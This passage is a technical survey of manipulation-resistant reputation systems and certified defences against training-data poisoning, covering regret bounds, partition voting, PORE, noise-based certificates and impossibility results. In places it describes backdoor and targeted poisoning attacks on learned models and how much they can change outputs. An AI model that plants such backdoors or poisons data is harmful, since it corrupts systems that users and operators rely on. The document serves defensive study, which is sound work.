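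The bound also depends on manipulators having trouble befriending honest users. Schoenebeck, Snook and Yu point out in *Sybil Detection Using Latent Network Structure* that earlier graph-based methods for detecting fake accounts usually make this assumption, and that those methods miss a simple attack found in real online systems. In an example from Yu and colleagues, each user has ten friends, about 1% of honest users vote on any given item, and an attacker hijacks 0.1% of the honest accounts. Even the best defence based only on the graph's structure may then admit about one fake account per hijacked friendship, so the number of fakes would be about 1% of the number of honest users, enough to match the honest vote.

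### Deciding about one merchant at a time

Users often need a decision about a particular case rather than a single best rule. For example, a shopper who has found a merchant wants to know whether to trust that merchant. In the collaborative filtering part of Christiano's thesis, each round therefore pairs one user with one merchant, and the system accepts or rejects the purchase. A rejected purchase has zero loss, and an accepted one has a loss between −1 and 1, which the user reports. The baseline is the loss H would have had by choosing the best set of merchants in advance, then accepting every purchase from those merchants and rejecting all others.

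An ordinary learning algorithm would minimise the total loss that all users report, which manipulators could exploit. Christiano's algorithm instead learns modifications to its own current behaviour. A modification names some users and merchants that should start dealing with each other, and some that should stop. For a given user and merchant, let J be the probability with which the algorithm currently favours "start", and C the probability with which it favours "stop". The system accepts the purchase with probability

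q = J/(J + C).

If J = 0.3 and C = 0.1, then q = 0.75. Applying the modifications would add 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 to this probability and subtract 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075, leaving it unchanged, so the modifications gain nothing. The learning algorithm does nearly as well as the best fixed modification, so no fixed modification could have gained much. One such modification is "the members of H buy from these merchants and no others". Since this holds for any H and any set of merchants, no group could have done much better by buying only from a fixed list of merchants.

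The regret is at most of order

ηT + N/η²,

where N now counts merchants as well as users. The first term grows with η and the second shrinks. They are equal when η³ = N/T, so the designer sets η = (N/T)^(1/3), and each term is then N^(1/3)·T^(2/3). Dividing by N, with k = T/N, gives k^(2/3) per participant. Christiano also proves that every algorithm must sometimes have regret of order √(NT), which is √k per participant.

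| Decisions per participant (k) | Christiano's bound, k^(2/3) | Lower bound, √k |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 464 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The algorithm may need a million decisions per participant to bring the loss per decision down to 0.01, while the lower bound shows only that at least 10,000 are necessary. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, the paper that introduced this approach, says a better algorithm can probably reach the lower bound.

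Part of the loss comes from experiments on users. The system learns nothing from a purchase it rejects, so it lets through a share η of those it would otherwise have blocked. With k = 1,000, this share is one in ten. The bound also does not depend on α, so it is no lower when 99% of users are honest than when 10% are. But it is still useful when most users are malicious, and the number of decisions each person needs does not grow with the size of the site, as *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* emphasises.

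The guarantee also requires zero loss to represent what the user would otherwise have done, because rejecting a proposal counts as zero loss. If someone who rejects a good film would watch a great one instead, the good film should count as a loss. The system filters proposals rather than searching for the best one, so it is more useful to a shopper who has found a bargain from an unknown seller than to one choosing among hundreds of merchants selling the same thing.

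*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* also covers dealings between two users. In its example, Alice can do Bob a favour at a loss of 1 to herself, and the benefit to Bob varies by chance. If Bob says he got nothing, others cannot tell whether he was unlucky, Alice only pretended to help, or he is lying. Suppose a favour is worth either 0 or 4, with equal probability, and half the users are honest. Ignoring constants, users need about 4,000 chances each to do a favour before the bound guarantees that honest users do better than they would by never helping anyone.

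This version also gives honest users a reason to lie, because what they pay or owe depends on the benefit they report. The paper uses the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, a result about bargaining, to show that no protocol can both give the full guarantee and make honest reporting everyone's best strategy in all cases.

### When users see only the result of their own choice

In the expert-advice problem, the system receives feedback on how every rule would have done, but a shopper normally learns only about the merchant they bought from. Learning theorists call a problem with this limited feedback a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits, because a gambler learns only about the machine they play.

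Christiano proves that pooling data barely helps here if there are many options. Suppose there are 1,000 users and 1,000 merchants, and each user makes 500 purchases. For each user and merchant, a coin flip decides whether the merchant is good (loss 0) or bad (loss 1) for that user. A merchant becomes bad for a user once that user has bought from it. Whatever the system recommends, its expected loss is at least one half per purchase.

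No user can try more than half of the merchants, so there is some merchant that at least half of the users never tried. The coin flip for this merchant came up good for about half of those users. Let H be this group of roughly 250 people. Because they never bought from this merchant, its loss for them stayed at 0 in every round. The baseline is therefore 0, yet they lost about 250 points each. (If they had bought there, the merchant would have turned bad after the first purchase, but regret uses the actual losses in each round and ignores such reactions.) The other users' experience didn't help, because it gave no information about the tastes of people in H.

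Christiano's bandit algorithm has a guarantee of order √(Sk) per user for S options, but this is less than k only when k is greater than S, by which point each user could have tried every option alone. If there are few options, the guarantee is useful even with an enormous number of rules for choosing among them. The filtering problem is easier because accepting or rejecting a proposal involves only two options, and because the system only has to judge the merchants that come up rather than find the right one.

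The counterexample depends on the guarantee covering every group, even accidental ones. The 250 users have nothing in common except the outcome of some coin flips, and nobody could have identified them beforehand. A designer who was willing to say what honest users have in common could exclude such groups from the guarantee.

### What stronger assumptions buy

Awerbuch and Kleinberg (2005), in *Competitive Collaborative Learning*, do make such an assumption. In their model, two honest users in the same coalition expect the same quality if they try the same resource at the same time. One member's experience is therefore evidence for the others, and the counterexample cannot arise. Their algorithm reduces the average regret per honest user to any chosen small constant in a time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. Earlier methods took time proportional to the size,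 according to a summary of the paper.

The assumption is reasonable for a file that is either corrupted or intact for everyone. It fails if a seller sends good products to well-known reviewers and poor ones to everybody else. Christiano thinks it is likely to fail whenever some resources are themselves adversarial, such as a manipulative merchant.

DSybil, the recommender that Yu and colleagues tested on Digg, assumes more about how honest people vote. It relies on a few very active honest voters, and it also needs each user to stay long enough to learn whom to trust and at least a fixed share of the items on offer to be good. In return, its bound is logarithmic, so going from 1,000 fake voters per item to ten billion multiplies it by only about 3.3. The bound also stays fixed however long the user stays, whereas Christiano's bounds keep growing with k, though more and more slowly.

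DSybil works when the same voters can advise the same person repeatedly, as on a news site where some people vote on hundreds of stories. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* deals with markets where only a handful of people know anything about a given seller, and a buyer may never meet the same adviser twice. To cover this case, it gives a weaker bound on the damage from each fake account.

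### Many fakes, heavy computation and entry fees

Christiano's bounds limit the harm per dishonest user, so an attacker can do more harm by opening more accounts. Suppose 1,000 honest users each make ten decisions in the expert-advice problem. With 111 equally active fakes, the simple bound allows about 1.1 of extra regret per honest user. With 9,000 fakes, it allows 30, which guarantees nothing because the worst possible regret is 20. The bound for honest minorities allows only about 5 with 9,000 fakes, but it also rises with the number of fakes. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* acknowledges that its bounds are too loose to discourage someone who can create large numbers of accounts.

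Dishonest users may also be much more active than honest ones. In the simple bound, T includes their rounds, so fake users who interact constantly with one another make the bound worse. For expert advice, Christiano gives a version that counts only the honest users' rounds. Its bound is larger, but by less than a factor of two when 10% of users are manipulative. Finding such a version for filtering remains an open problem.

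Computation time is another obstacle. At every decision, the filtering algorithm solves a large optimisation problem over a matrix, in time that grows faster than the square of the number of users. For a million users, that means well over a trillion steps before each purchase. Christiano suggests that methods based on random walks might be much faster, but he has no proven algorithm of this kind. The version for expert advice that treats users separately takes far less computation, because it needs only one number for each rule and user, but it cannot use friendships.

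The model also assumes that each user reports a loss before the next user decides. If 1,000 purchases are under way at once, the regret of the original filtering protocol is at least of order 1,000, no matter how few manipulators there are.

To deal with large numbers of fake users, Christiano proposes entry fees. The site would charge every new user and redistribute the money so that adding malicious users left the honest ones no worse off. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* sketches a variant with deposits. If a bad deal could cost an established user at most $50, a newcomer would deposit at least $50 before each deal with that user and get it back if the deal went well. An attacker could then recover the money only by behaving usefully. Neither work proves that such a scheme achieves its aim, and the fee must be low enough for honest newcomers to afford.

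*Peace Through Superior Puzzling* presents a later defence that reduces the burden on honest users, although it requires computation instead of money. In earlier schemes, honest participants had to do computation in proportion to the attacker's. Under the paper's algorithm, they do computation at a rate of order √(AJ) + J, where A is the attacker's rate of computation and J is the rate at which honest participants join. If A is 10,000 units an hour and 100 honest people join in that time, they do about 1,100 units between them, or 11 each. The paper also proves that no algorithm in a large family can do substantially better. The defence makes a large number of fakes harder to maintain, which helps to justify a budget for them. Christiano's redistributed fees would also compensate honest users for the harm done by the fakes that get in, but this defence does not.

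## Certifying that a particular recommendation or prediction will not change

Christiano's guarantees bound the total loss of a group of users, which leaves open whether fake accounts could have changed one particular recommendation. A certificate settles this for a single output. Write g(T, x) for the system's answer to case x after training on the dataset T. A certificate of size ρ is a proof that

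g(U, x) = g(T, x)

for every dataset U that differs from T by at most ρ inserted or deleted records. The attacker may know x and spend the whole budget on it, so a certificate covers targeted poisoning, which a bound on average error does not. (Steinhardt and colleagues also call their defences "certified", but they bound the average error.)

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gives a simple way to obtain certificates for almost any learning method. The system divides the training records into k separate parts, trains one model on each part, and gives the answer that most models vote for. An inserted record lands in only one part, so it can change only one model's vote.

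Suppose 1,000 models judge a message, and 700 vote "legitimate", 200 vote "spam" and 100 vote "advertising". Each inserted record can at worst move one vote from "legitimate" to "spam", which reduces the lead of 500 by two. After 249 insertions the vote is at least 451 to 449. After 250 it could be 450 to 450, and the result depends on the rule for ties. Levine and Feizi number the possible answers and let the lower number win. The certificate is therefore 250 if "legitimate" has a lower number than "spam", and 249 if not. In general, if answer c has the most votes,

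ρ = ⌊(n_c − max(n_c′ + 1[c′ < c])) / 2⌋,

where n_c is the number of votes for c, the maximum runs over all other answers c′, and 1[c′ < c] is 1 if c′ would win a tie against c and 0 if not.

The proof assumes nothing about how the models learn, and it treats any model trained on a part the attacker has changed as completely under the attacker's control. But it does require that adding or deleting a record affect only that record's part. If the site assigned records to parts in turn as they arrived, deleting one early record would shift all the later ones and could change every model. Levine and Feizi instead use a fixed formula to assign each record to a part based on its contents. They also sort the records within each part and fix the random seed, so that the same part always produces the same model.

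Deleting a record also changes one vote, but replacing a record can change two, because the old record leaves one part and the new one may enter another. The certificate for 249 insertions therefore covers only 124 replacements. Changing a label also counts as a replacement, unless the formula ignores labels when it assigns records to parts.

Accounts with many records weaken the certificate further. If each account has 20 ratings spread over 20 parts, 249 changes amount to only 12 fake accounts. A single account with 500 ratings could reach 500 parts and overturn the vote. A site can avoid this by putting all of an account's ratings in the same part. The certificate then covers 249 fake accounts, however active they are. It covers the same number of hijacked accounts, since changing an account's ratings no longer moves them to another part.

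Some methods deliberately use each record in several models. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) splits the data into smaller pieces and uses each piece in several models. One record can then change several votes, but there are more votes in total, and some of the affected models may already have voted for the runner-up. Counting the worst-case vote changes piece by piece can therefore give a larger certificate.

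### The cost of small training sets

A vote among k models cannot have a certificate larger than k/2, so a large certificate requires splitting the training data into many parts, which leaves each model with less data to learn from. Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on images of handwritten digits (MNIST, 60,000 training images), photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10, 50,000) and traffic signs (GTSRB, about 39,000). The last column shows how many insertions or deletions half of the test images could withstand and still be classified correctly.

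| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified changes for half the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |

For the digits, 448 changes are about 0.7% of the training data, while for the photographs, nine changes are less than 0.02%. Using more parts made the photograph certificates smaller because the models became too inaccurate to agree.

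Part of this gap may be unavoidable. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least n clean examples to get a case right, no method can withstand more than about N/n poisoned records in a dataset of N. The limit for a digit that a model can recognise after 50 examples would then be roughly 60,000/50 = 1,200 poisoned records, while the limit for a photograph that takes 5,000 examples would be about ten. If the conjecture is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

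Certification reduces accuracy much less when attackers can change labels but not images, because every model can then learn from all the images, and only its labels have to come from its own part of the data. Levine and Feizi's version for this case, with 1,000 parts, classified 89% of the photographs correctly, and for half of them the classification was certified to withstand 392 changed labels.

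### PORE and lists of recommendations

A recommender usually shows a list, and an attack may replace only some of the items. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PORE*, therefore certify a minimum number of items that will stay on the list. A recommender is (e, r)-provably robust for a user if, with at most e fake users, it still recommends at least r of the N items it would recommend without an attack. The fake users may rate any number of items in any way, and the attacker may know all the genuine ratings and the algorithm.

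PORE trains many recommenders, each on all the ratings from a random subset of s users. Each recommender nominates items for the users in its subset, and PORE recommends the N items with the most nominations. A fake user can affect only the subsets that contain it.

Suppose a site has 943 genuine users and draws subsets of 200. If one fake user joins, it will be in about 21% of the subsets that include a given genuine user, Maya. Each recommender nominates one film for her. Her list has five places. Without the fake user, five films would each get 16% of the nominations and ten others would each get 2%.

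After the attack, the clean subsets still give each of the five films at least 79% of its former share, or 12.6% of all nominations, and give each of the other films about 1.6%. The attacker controls the remaining 21% of nominations. Lifting one outside film past 12.6% takes 11 of those 21 percentage points, and lifting two would take 22. The attacker can therefore replace at most one film, so r = 4.

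This calculation relies on each recommender having only one nomination. Jia and colleagues compared PORE with a direct extension of an earlier method for classifiers. The extension considers items one at a time, and in the example the attacker could raise any single outsider to nearly 23%, so it would certify none of Maya's five films. On the largest dataset in the experiments, the extension's certified performance fell to zero with one fake user.

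To compute r, PORE has to know how often each item would be nominated over all possible subsets, of which there are far too many to try. It proceeds as follows:

1. It draws a manageable number of random subsets, usually 100,000, and counts the nominations.
2. It uses a standard confidence interval to find a lower bound on the true share of each item it wants to keep and an upper bound for each other item.
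3. It works out how far e fake users could change these shares.
4. It searches for the largest r at which the attacker cannot bring in enough outside items to leave fewer than r of the originals.

With the default settings, the probability that r is wrong for any user is at most 0.1%.

The experiments used three sets of MovieLens film ratings, one with 943 users, one with 6,040 users, and one with about ten million ratings. Jia and colleagues hid a quarter of each user's ratings and measured precision, the share of ten recommended films that were among the hidden ones. Applying the same calculation to the hidden films gives a certified precision, a lower bound that holds under any attack within the budget. PORE's certified precision was above zero on all three sets, but only for moderate numbers of fake users.

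The theorem's formula limits how many fake users a certificate can cover. With subsets of 200 from 943 users, one nomination per recommender and lists of ten, the maximum is ten fake users, about 1% of the genuine users, even if every clean recommender nominates the same film. With subsets of 500 from 6,040 users, the maximum is 27, or about 0.4%. Smaller subsets raise the maximum because fewer of them contain a fake user, but each recommender then learns from fewer people.

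PORE cost little accuracy in these tests. The table shows precision without an attack for two standard algorithms.

| Algorithm | Users | One ordinary recommender | PORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item-based recommendation | 943 | 33.1% | 33.3% |
| Item-based recommendation | 6,040 | 27.0% | 26.3% |
| Bayesian Personalized Ranking | 943 | 35.0% | 35.2% |
| Bayesian Personalized Ranking | 6,040 | 32.4% | 36.3% |

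These figures come from subsets of 300 and 1,000 users, larger than the default 200 and 500 in the certification tests. With subsets of 300, the maximum for the smaller site falls from ten fake users to six. Jia and colleagues report that precision without an attack changed little with subset size, so the comparison is probably still fair. The computation required is a more serious problem, because a site must train thousands of recommenders instead of one.

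PORE also does not protect against an attacker who only wants to promote one product. Keeping nine of a user's ten recommendations would be a good result by PORE's measure, but the attacker's product could still take the tenth place on every user's page. A marketplace might want a guaranteed limit on how many genuine users see the promoted item, which Jia and colleagues leave to future work.

### Adding noise to the whole dataset

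Drawing random subsets is one form of randomised smoothing. The general method makes many random, noisy versions of the training data, trains a model on each and takes a vote. If an attack changes the data only slightly, the noisy versions stay much the same, so the vote shares cannot change much.

For subsampling alone, the certificate is easy to calculate. Suppose the attacker can replace m of n records and each model trains on k records, drawn at random with replacement. The probability that a model sees any poisoned record is

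p = 1 − (1 − m/n)^k.

The winner can lose at most a share p of the votes and the runner-up can gain at most p, so the answer cannot change if the winner's lead is greater than 2p. With k = 100 and 0.5% of the records poisoned, p is about 39%, so the lead must exceed 79 percentage points. With 1% poisoned, the lead would have to exceed 127 points, which is impossible.

This calculation assumes that a single poisoned record corrupts the whole model, which is too pessimistic if the attacker can change each record only slightly. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, by Rose and Oprea, takes the size of the changes into account. It describes the attacker with four numbers:

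- how many training records the attacker can corrupt
- how far the features of each one, such as the pixels of an image, can change
- how far its label can change
- how far the attacker can change the test case itself

Earlier certificates usually gave a single radius, such as a number of records. Rose and Oprea instead define a robustness region, the set of all combinations of the four numbers for which the prediction provably stays the same. A prediction might withstand large changes to a few records or small changes to many, and a single radius cannot express both.

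The method draws a random subsample and adds random noise to its features and labels, and to the test case if the attacker can alter that. Noise blurs the difference between an original record and a slightly altered one. To measure what remains of the difference, Rose and Oprea use f-divergences. For two probability distributions P and Q, with densities p and q,

D_f(P‖Q) = E_Q[f(p/q)],

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical. One member of this family is total variation, the largest amount by which the two distributions can disagree about the probability of any event. If the total variation between the noisy datasets before and after an attack is at most τ, no answer's vote share can change by more than τ, and a lead greater than 2τ is safe.

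Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the attacker can move each corrupted record's features by a distance of at most ε. If a subsample contains s corrupted records, the total variation between its two noisy versions is at most 2Φ(ε√s/2σ) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Rose and Oprea average this over the number of corrupted records a subsample might contain:

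τ = Σₛ P(s) · (2Φ(ε√s/2σ) − 1).

Here P(s) is the binomial probability of drawing s corrupted records in k draws. The table shows the lead, in percentage points, that a prediction must exceed. Its values come from this formula with k = 100 and σ = 0.5, a setting from the paper's experiments on digits.

| Share of records corrupted | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | Any change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 17 | 33 | 57 | 79 |
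| 1% | 30 | 58 | 96 | Impossible |
| 2% | 49 | 92 | Impossible | Impossible |

A prediction with a lead of 60 points is therefore safe against a change of size 1 in each of 0.5% of the records, size 0.5 in 1%, or size 0.25 in 2%. Pixels run from 0 to 1, so a change of size 1 could turn one black pixel white or shift all 784 pixels by about 0.04. Rose and Oprea's own certificates combine many divergences and can be larger than these. The calculation treats each source of noise separately, so a designer can combine subsampling with different kinds of feature and label noise without deriving a new proof each time.

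The fourth number covers backdoor attacks, in which poisoned training data makes a model respond to a trigger that the attacker later adds to a test case. Partition voting also protects against these attacks, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that it does so only if the trigger would not fool models trained on unpoisoned data. Rose and Oprea's framework removes this condition for triggers up to a stated size by including the change to the test case in the bound.

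They tested it with 10,000 models on digits and 1,000 on photographs. In telling 1s from 7s, with 2% of the training images poisoned and a backdoor trigger of size 1, it correctly classified and certified more than 45% of test images. An older method, RAB, which adds noise to the full dataset without subsampling, gave no useful certificates when more than 0.5% of the training images were poisoned. Each RAB model trains on every poisoned record, so withstanding 2% would take so much noise that the model could no longer learn.

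That is a clear improvement over RAB, but the guarantee is still modest. Slightly more than half of the test images are 1s, so a rule that always answers "1" would have a higher certified accuracy at any level of poisoning.

The other results show where noise helps. For digits, limiting each change to size 1 gave much larger certificates than allowing any change, but limiting it to size 2 gave almost no advantage. Adding noise to labels helped only when there were two possible answers. On 1s and 7s, heavy noise on both images and labels extended the certificates to as much as 3.5% of the training data. Rose and Oprea say they do not yet understand well when to discard more records and when to add more noise.

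The framework also assumes that the attacker replaces records without adding or deleting any. This assumption fits a fixed collection of images better than a site where anyone can open an account.

### Exact certificates for very small models

All these certificates are sound, meaning that any protection they certify is real. They are not complete, because an answer without a certificate may still be safe. For example, a vote of 510 to 490 can be certified against at most ten insertions, but there may be no real set of ten records that could change ten models in the way the attacker needs.

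*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, by Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), removes this gap for small problems and certifies ordinary training, without a vote or added noise. The method expresses the attacker's possible changes, every step of training and the final test as a single optimisation problem. The problem includes a yes-or-no variable for each record, indicating whether the attacker has changed it. A solver then searches for the changes that do the most damage.

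The solver tracks the damage from the worst attack it has found so far and a proven upper limit on the damage from any attack. When the two are equal, the certificate is exact, and the solver has found an attack that achieves it. If time runs out first, the upper limit is still a valid certificate, though it may be loose.

The experiments used models with a single linear layer and datasets of 80, 100 and 320 training records. In one test, an attacker changed labels in a set of 100 points that form two interlocking crescents. Within the one-hour limit, the solver could prove which attack was worst only when the attacker changed five labels or fewer. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100, and about 17 trillion ways to choose ten. The solver doesn't have to check each one separately, but the problem still gets harder very quickly.

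In a second test, an attacker trying to disrupt training could alter 50 of 320 labels in a set of diabetes records, each by a limited amount. The optimal attack made the training error rise and fall repeatedly instead of settling. An exact method can reveal attacks like this and show how pessimistic faster certificates are. In all these experiments, earlier methods that bound each training step separately, such as Abstract Gradient Training, gave a guaranteed accuracy of 0%. Those methods were designed for larger datasets, where a few bad records matter less.

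The certificate applies to one training run, with fixed starting values for the model and a fixed order of the records. Each poisoned record must have the same position in that order as the record it replaces. If a site retrains with a different random seed, it needs a new certificate. Exact certification is therefore a research tool for now, far from practical for a recommender with millions of ratings.

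### Stable answers can be wrong

A certificate guarantees that an output would stay the same on slightly different data, but it gives no evidence that the output is correct. Suppose 700 of 1,000 models recommend a phone charger that overheats, and the recommendation is certified against 249 insertions. The certificate covers honest records as well as false ones, so if 200 buyers report the fault, their reports provably cannot change the recommendation. A site that wants larger certificates will therefore need more honest reports to correct a bad recommendation.

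Certified accuracy avoids part of this problem because it counts only correct answers. But calculating it requires a test set with known answers, which a site does not have for tomorrow's recommendations.

### The data may already contain the attack

Published experiments usually start from a clean dataset and test what an attacker could then do. But an operator has only the current data, which may already include fake records. A partition-voting certificate can still be useful in this case because the condition on T and U is symmetric. If the current data gives a certificate of 249 and contains at most 249 fake records, deleting them all would not change the answer.

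With more fakes, the certificate may protect the attacker's result. Suppose the honest data would give 300 votes to a merchant and 600 to a rival. An attacker inserts 400 records that move 400 votes from the rival to the merchant, making the count 700 to 200. The operator correctly computes a certificate of 249 for this merchant, but it only shows that another 249 records would not undo the fraud. Someone has to limit the number of existing fakes by other means, such as checking accounts, before the operator can infer anything about the clean outcome from the certificate.

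PORE has a stricter requirement. It calculates r from a clean set of ratings, and the result covers fake users who join afterwards. Jia and colleagues suggest using a sample from the clean population, but a site with many unidentified fake users may not have one.

### Averages hide the unprotected cases

In Levine and Feizi's first test on digits, the predictions for half of the images were certified to withstand 448 changes. Some of the predictions for the other half, which could not be certified at that level, may change after far fewer. Similarly, a certified precision of 30% for lists of ten could mean that every user is sure to keep three good recommendations, or that 30% of users are sure to keep ten and the rest have no guarantee.

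The cases without protection are those where the models disagree, and some groups may have more of them than others. On a shopping site, these groups could include new merchants with few reviews and customers with unusual tastes. An attacker who chooses the target will look for these cases. A site could make the figures more useful by publishing certificate sizes separately for small merchants or new users, or by having a person review important decisions with small certificates.

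The average can also be too pessimistic about a single attack. Levine and Feizi let the attacker choose different records to alter for each test case, up to the full budget each time, but the records that would change one answer may not change another. If 60% of cases are certified for a given budget, no attack within that budget can change those answers, and a single attack might also fail to change most of the other 40%. Research on "collective" certificates, which *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* mentions in connection with a method called Hash Bagging, tries to bound how many answers one attack can change. Such a bound is useful to a site operator worried about widespread damage, but not to a merchant who needs to know whether their own case is protected.

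## How much error no method can avoid

A small certificate may only mean that the method is weak, because another method might certify more on the same data. But there are some errors that no method can avoid. Kearns and Li gave the basic argument for this in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, and it is reused in many later proofs of such limits. The argument considers two worlds with different right answers, where an attacker in each alters the data so that it looks the same in both. A learner that sees only the data has to give the same answer in both worlds, so it is wrong in at least one.

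### Two worlds with identical data

Suppose a mail service has to classify invoices from unknown senders. In world A these are legitimate, and in world B they are spam. They make up one in nine honest messages, and the rest are easy to classify and the same in both worlds. The noise is malicious, so chance hands the attacker 10% of the training examples to replace. In world A he replaces them all with invoices labelled "spam", and in world B with invoices labelled "legitimate". Out of 1,000 examples, the filter sees these numbers on average:

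| Training examples | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices labelled "legitimate" | 100 (honest) | 100 (false) |
| Invoices labelled "spam" | 100 (false) | 100 (honest) |
| Other messages | 800 | 800 |

A filter that accepts the invoices gets them all wrong in world B, and a filter that rejects them gets them all wrong in world A. Either way, it misclassifies one honest message in nine, or about 11%. A million examples would be no more informative, because they would include 100,000 invoices with each label. If the filter labels each invoice at random with equal probability, it gets half of them wrong on average in both worlds, so randomness can halve the expected error but cannot remove it.

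For a noise rate η, let ε be the share of honest messages that are invoices. True invoice labels make up a share (1 − η)ε of the examples, and false ones make up η. The two worlds look alike when these are equal:

(1 − η)ε = η, so ε = η/(1 − η).

A noise rate of 1% makes an error of 1.01% unavoidable, and a rate of 20% makes an error of 25% unavoidable. Kearns and Li state the equivalent limit on noise. To guarantee an error below ε, a learner needs a noise rate below ε/(1 + ε), which is 9.1% for an error of 10%. The argument also applies at higher noise rates, because the attacker can leave some of the examples he controls unchanged.

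The limit is fairly tight. Kearns and Li also show that, with enough data, the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples has an error below ε if the noise rate is under ε/4. But getting close to the limit takes a lot of data. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that a learner needs on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples when the noise rate is Δ below the limit, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases for which the candidate rules include every possible combination of answers. With ε = 0.1, d = 10 and constants ignored, the learner needs 2,000 examples when Δ is 0.01 and 110,000 when Δ is 0.001.

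Random false labels do much less damage than an attacker's. If 10% of labels were wrong by chance, the 111 invoices in 1,000 honest messages would have about 100 true labels and 11 false ones, so the majority label would be correct. Blanc and colleagues call such noise "benign" because it affects all examples in the same way. An attacker can put all the false labels on the one kind of message that is in doubt.

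The limit is far stricter if a site records only likes. Suppose one popular item gets 90% of honest likes, 100 niche items get 0.1% each, and everybody dislikes another item. An attacker who supplies about 0.1% of the likes can make the disliked item look like the niche ones. The learner must either drop all 101 items, losing 10% of what people like, or risk recommending the one they dislike. If the site also recorded dislikes, the learner could aim for the same 10% error at noise rates almost a hundred times higher.

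### When the attacker knows which case is coming

*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who sees both the training data and the case the system will have to decide, and who may then change a share η of the training records. How much this raises the unavoidable error depends on whether at least one candidate rule is perfect.

Suppose first that one rule is right about every honest case. There are 10,000 records and η is 0.001, so the attacker can change ten of them. Ten rare kinds of message each make up 0.1% of honest mail, with about ten records each. An attacker who doesn't know which case will be tested can relabel the records of one kind, which causes errors in 0.1% of cases. An attacker who knows the case can relabel the records of whichever kind it belongs to. This works for all ten kinds, so the error is about 1%,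 or dη with d = 10. Hanneke and others proved in 2022 that the best achievable error is of this order.

If no rule is perfect, a learner is judged by its excess error, which is how much its error exceeds that of the best rule. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that the smallest achievable excess error is of order √(dη), ignoring logarithmic factors. With the same d and η, that is 0.1 instead of 0.01, ignoring constants. The larger figure applies to most rating sites, because honest people disagree about the same product and no rule can predict all their ratings.

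### The poisoned coin

Coin tosses are the simplest example of records that can conflict even when no one has tampered with them. In the poisoned coin problem, the learner sees n tosses of a coin with unknown bias and has to predict one more. The attacker knows the outcome of that extra toss and may change a share η of the n tosses the learner sees.

Suppose the coin is fair, there are 10,000 tosses, and the attacker may change 100 of them. The obvious learner predicts that the extra toss will match whichever side came up more often. The number of heads has a standard deviation of 50, so it is within 100 of 5,000 about 95% of the time. If the extra toss was heads and heads are ahead, the attacker turns enough heads into tails to reverse the majority. If tails are already ahead, he does nothing. The learner is wrong about 98% of the time, while random guessing would be wrong half the time.

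Other deterministic learners have the same weakness. Any sensible one predicts heads for a coin that nearly always lands heads and tails for one that nearly always lands tails, so at some bias in between it gives each answer about half the time. At that bias, an attacker can reverse the prediction on almost any sample by changing a small multiple of √n data points. A budget η of order 1/√n, which shrinks as the data grows, is therefore enough to push the error close to 1.

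A learner can avoid this by using less data. Suppose it draws 101 tosses at random and predicts the majority among them. The attacker's 100 changes lower the overall share of heads from 50% to 49%, which changes about one toss in the subsample. The learner's chance of predicting heads falls only from 50% to 42%, so it is wrong 58% of the time instead of 98%. With subsamples of about 1/η tosses, the excess error is of order √η.

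No learner can do much better. Suppose η = 1%, and consider coins that land heads between 40% and 60% of the time. A useful learner must mostly predict tails at the low end of this range and mostly predict heads at the high end. The attacker can shift a coin's apparent bias by one percentage point in either direction, which covers a tenth of the range. So for some coin in the range, this shift must change the learner's chance of predicting heads by several percentage points. With d coins, the attacker can use all the corrupted tosses on the coin that matters, which accounts for only 1/d of the data. He then controls a fraction dη of that coin's tosses, so the bound becomes √(dη).

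Subsampling fails if the attacker can see the draw, but Chornomaz and colleagues show that another design keeps the full guarantee even if he sees every random choice. The learner uses all the data to calculate q, the probability that a random subsample would lead it to predict heads. It then draws a random number r between 0 and 1 and predicts heads if r is at most q. The attacker can lower q only from 50% to 42%, so knowing r helps him only when r falls between those values, which happens 8% of the time. The guarantee requires r to be independent of the case. If a site kept the same r for years, an attacker with a choice of targets could look for a product whose q was just above r.

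When there are many candidate rules, a standard method from differential privacy is to pick rule h at random with probability proportional to exp(−t·L(h)), where L(h) is the rule's error on the training data. Changing a share η of the records changes each L(h) by at most η, so it changes each rule's probability by a factor of at most e^(2tη). With 1,000 rules, η = 0.0001 and t = 263, this factor is about 1.05, and the chosen rule's training error is on average at most 0.026 above the best rule's.

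The exact theorem gives little information about systems of ordinary size. For d = 10 and η = 0.001, it puts the excess error between 0.003 and 20, but an error rate can never exceed 1. The upper bound falls below 1 only when η is below about four in ten million. The error is also an average over randomly drawn cases, so a victim the attacker chooses may fare worse.

### Large models trained on varied users

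El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, argue that no large model can be both highly accurate and secure. Their argument about poisoning runs as follows:

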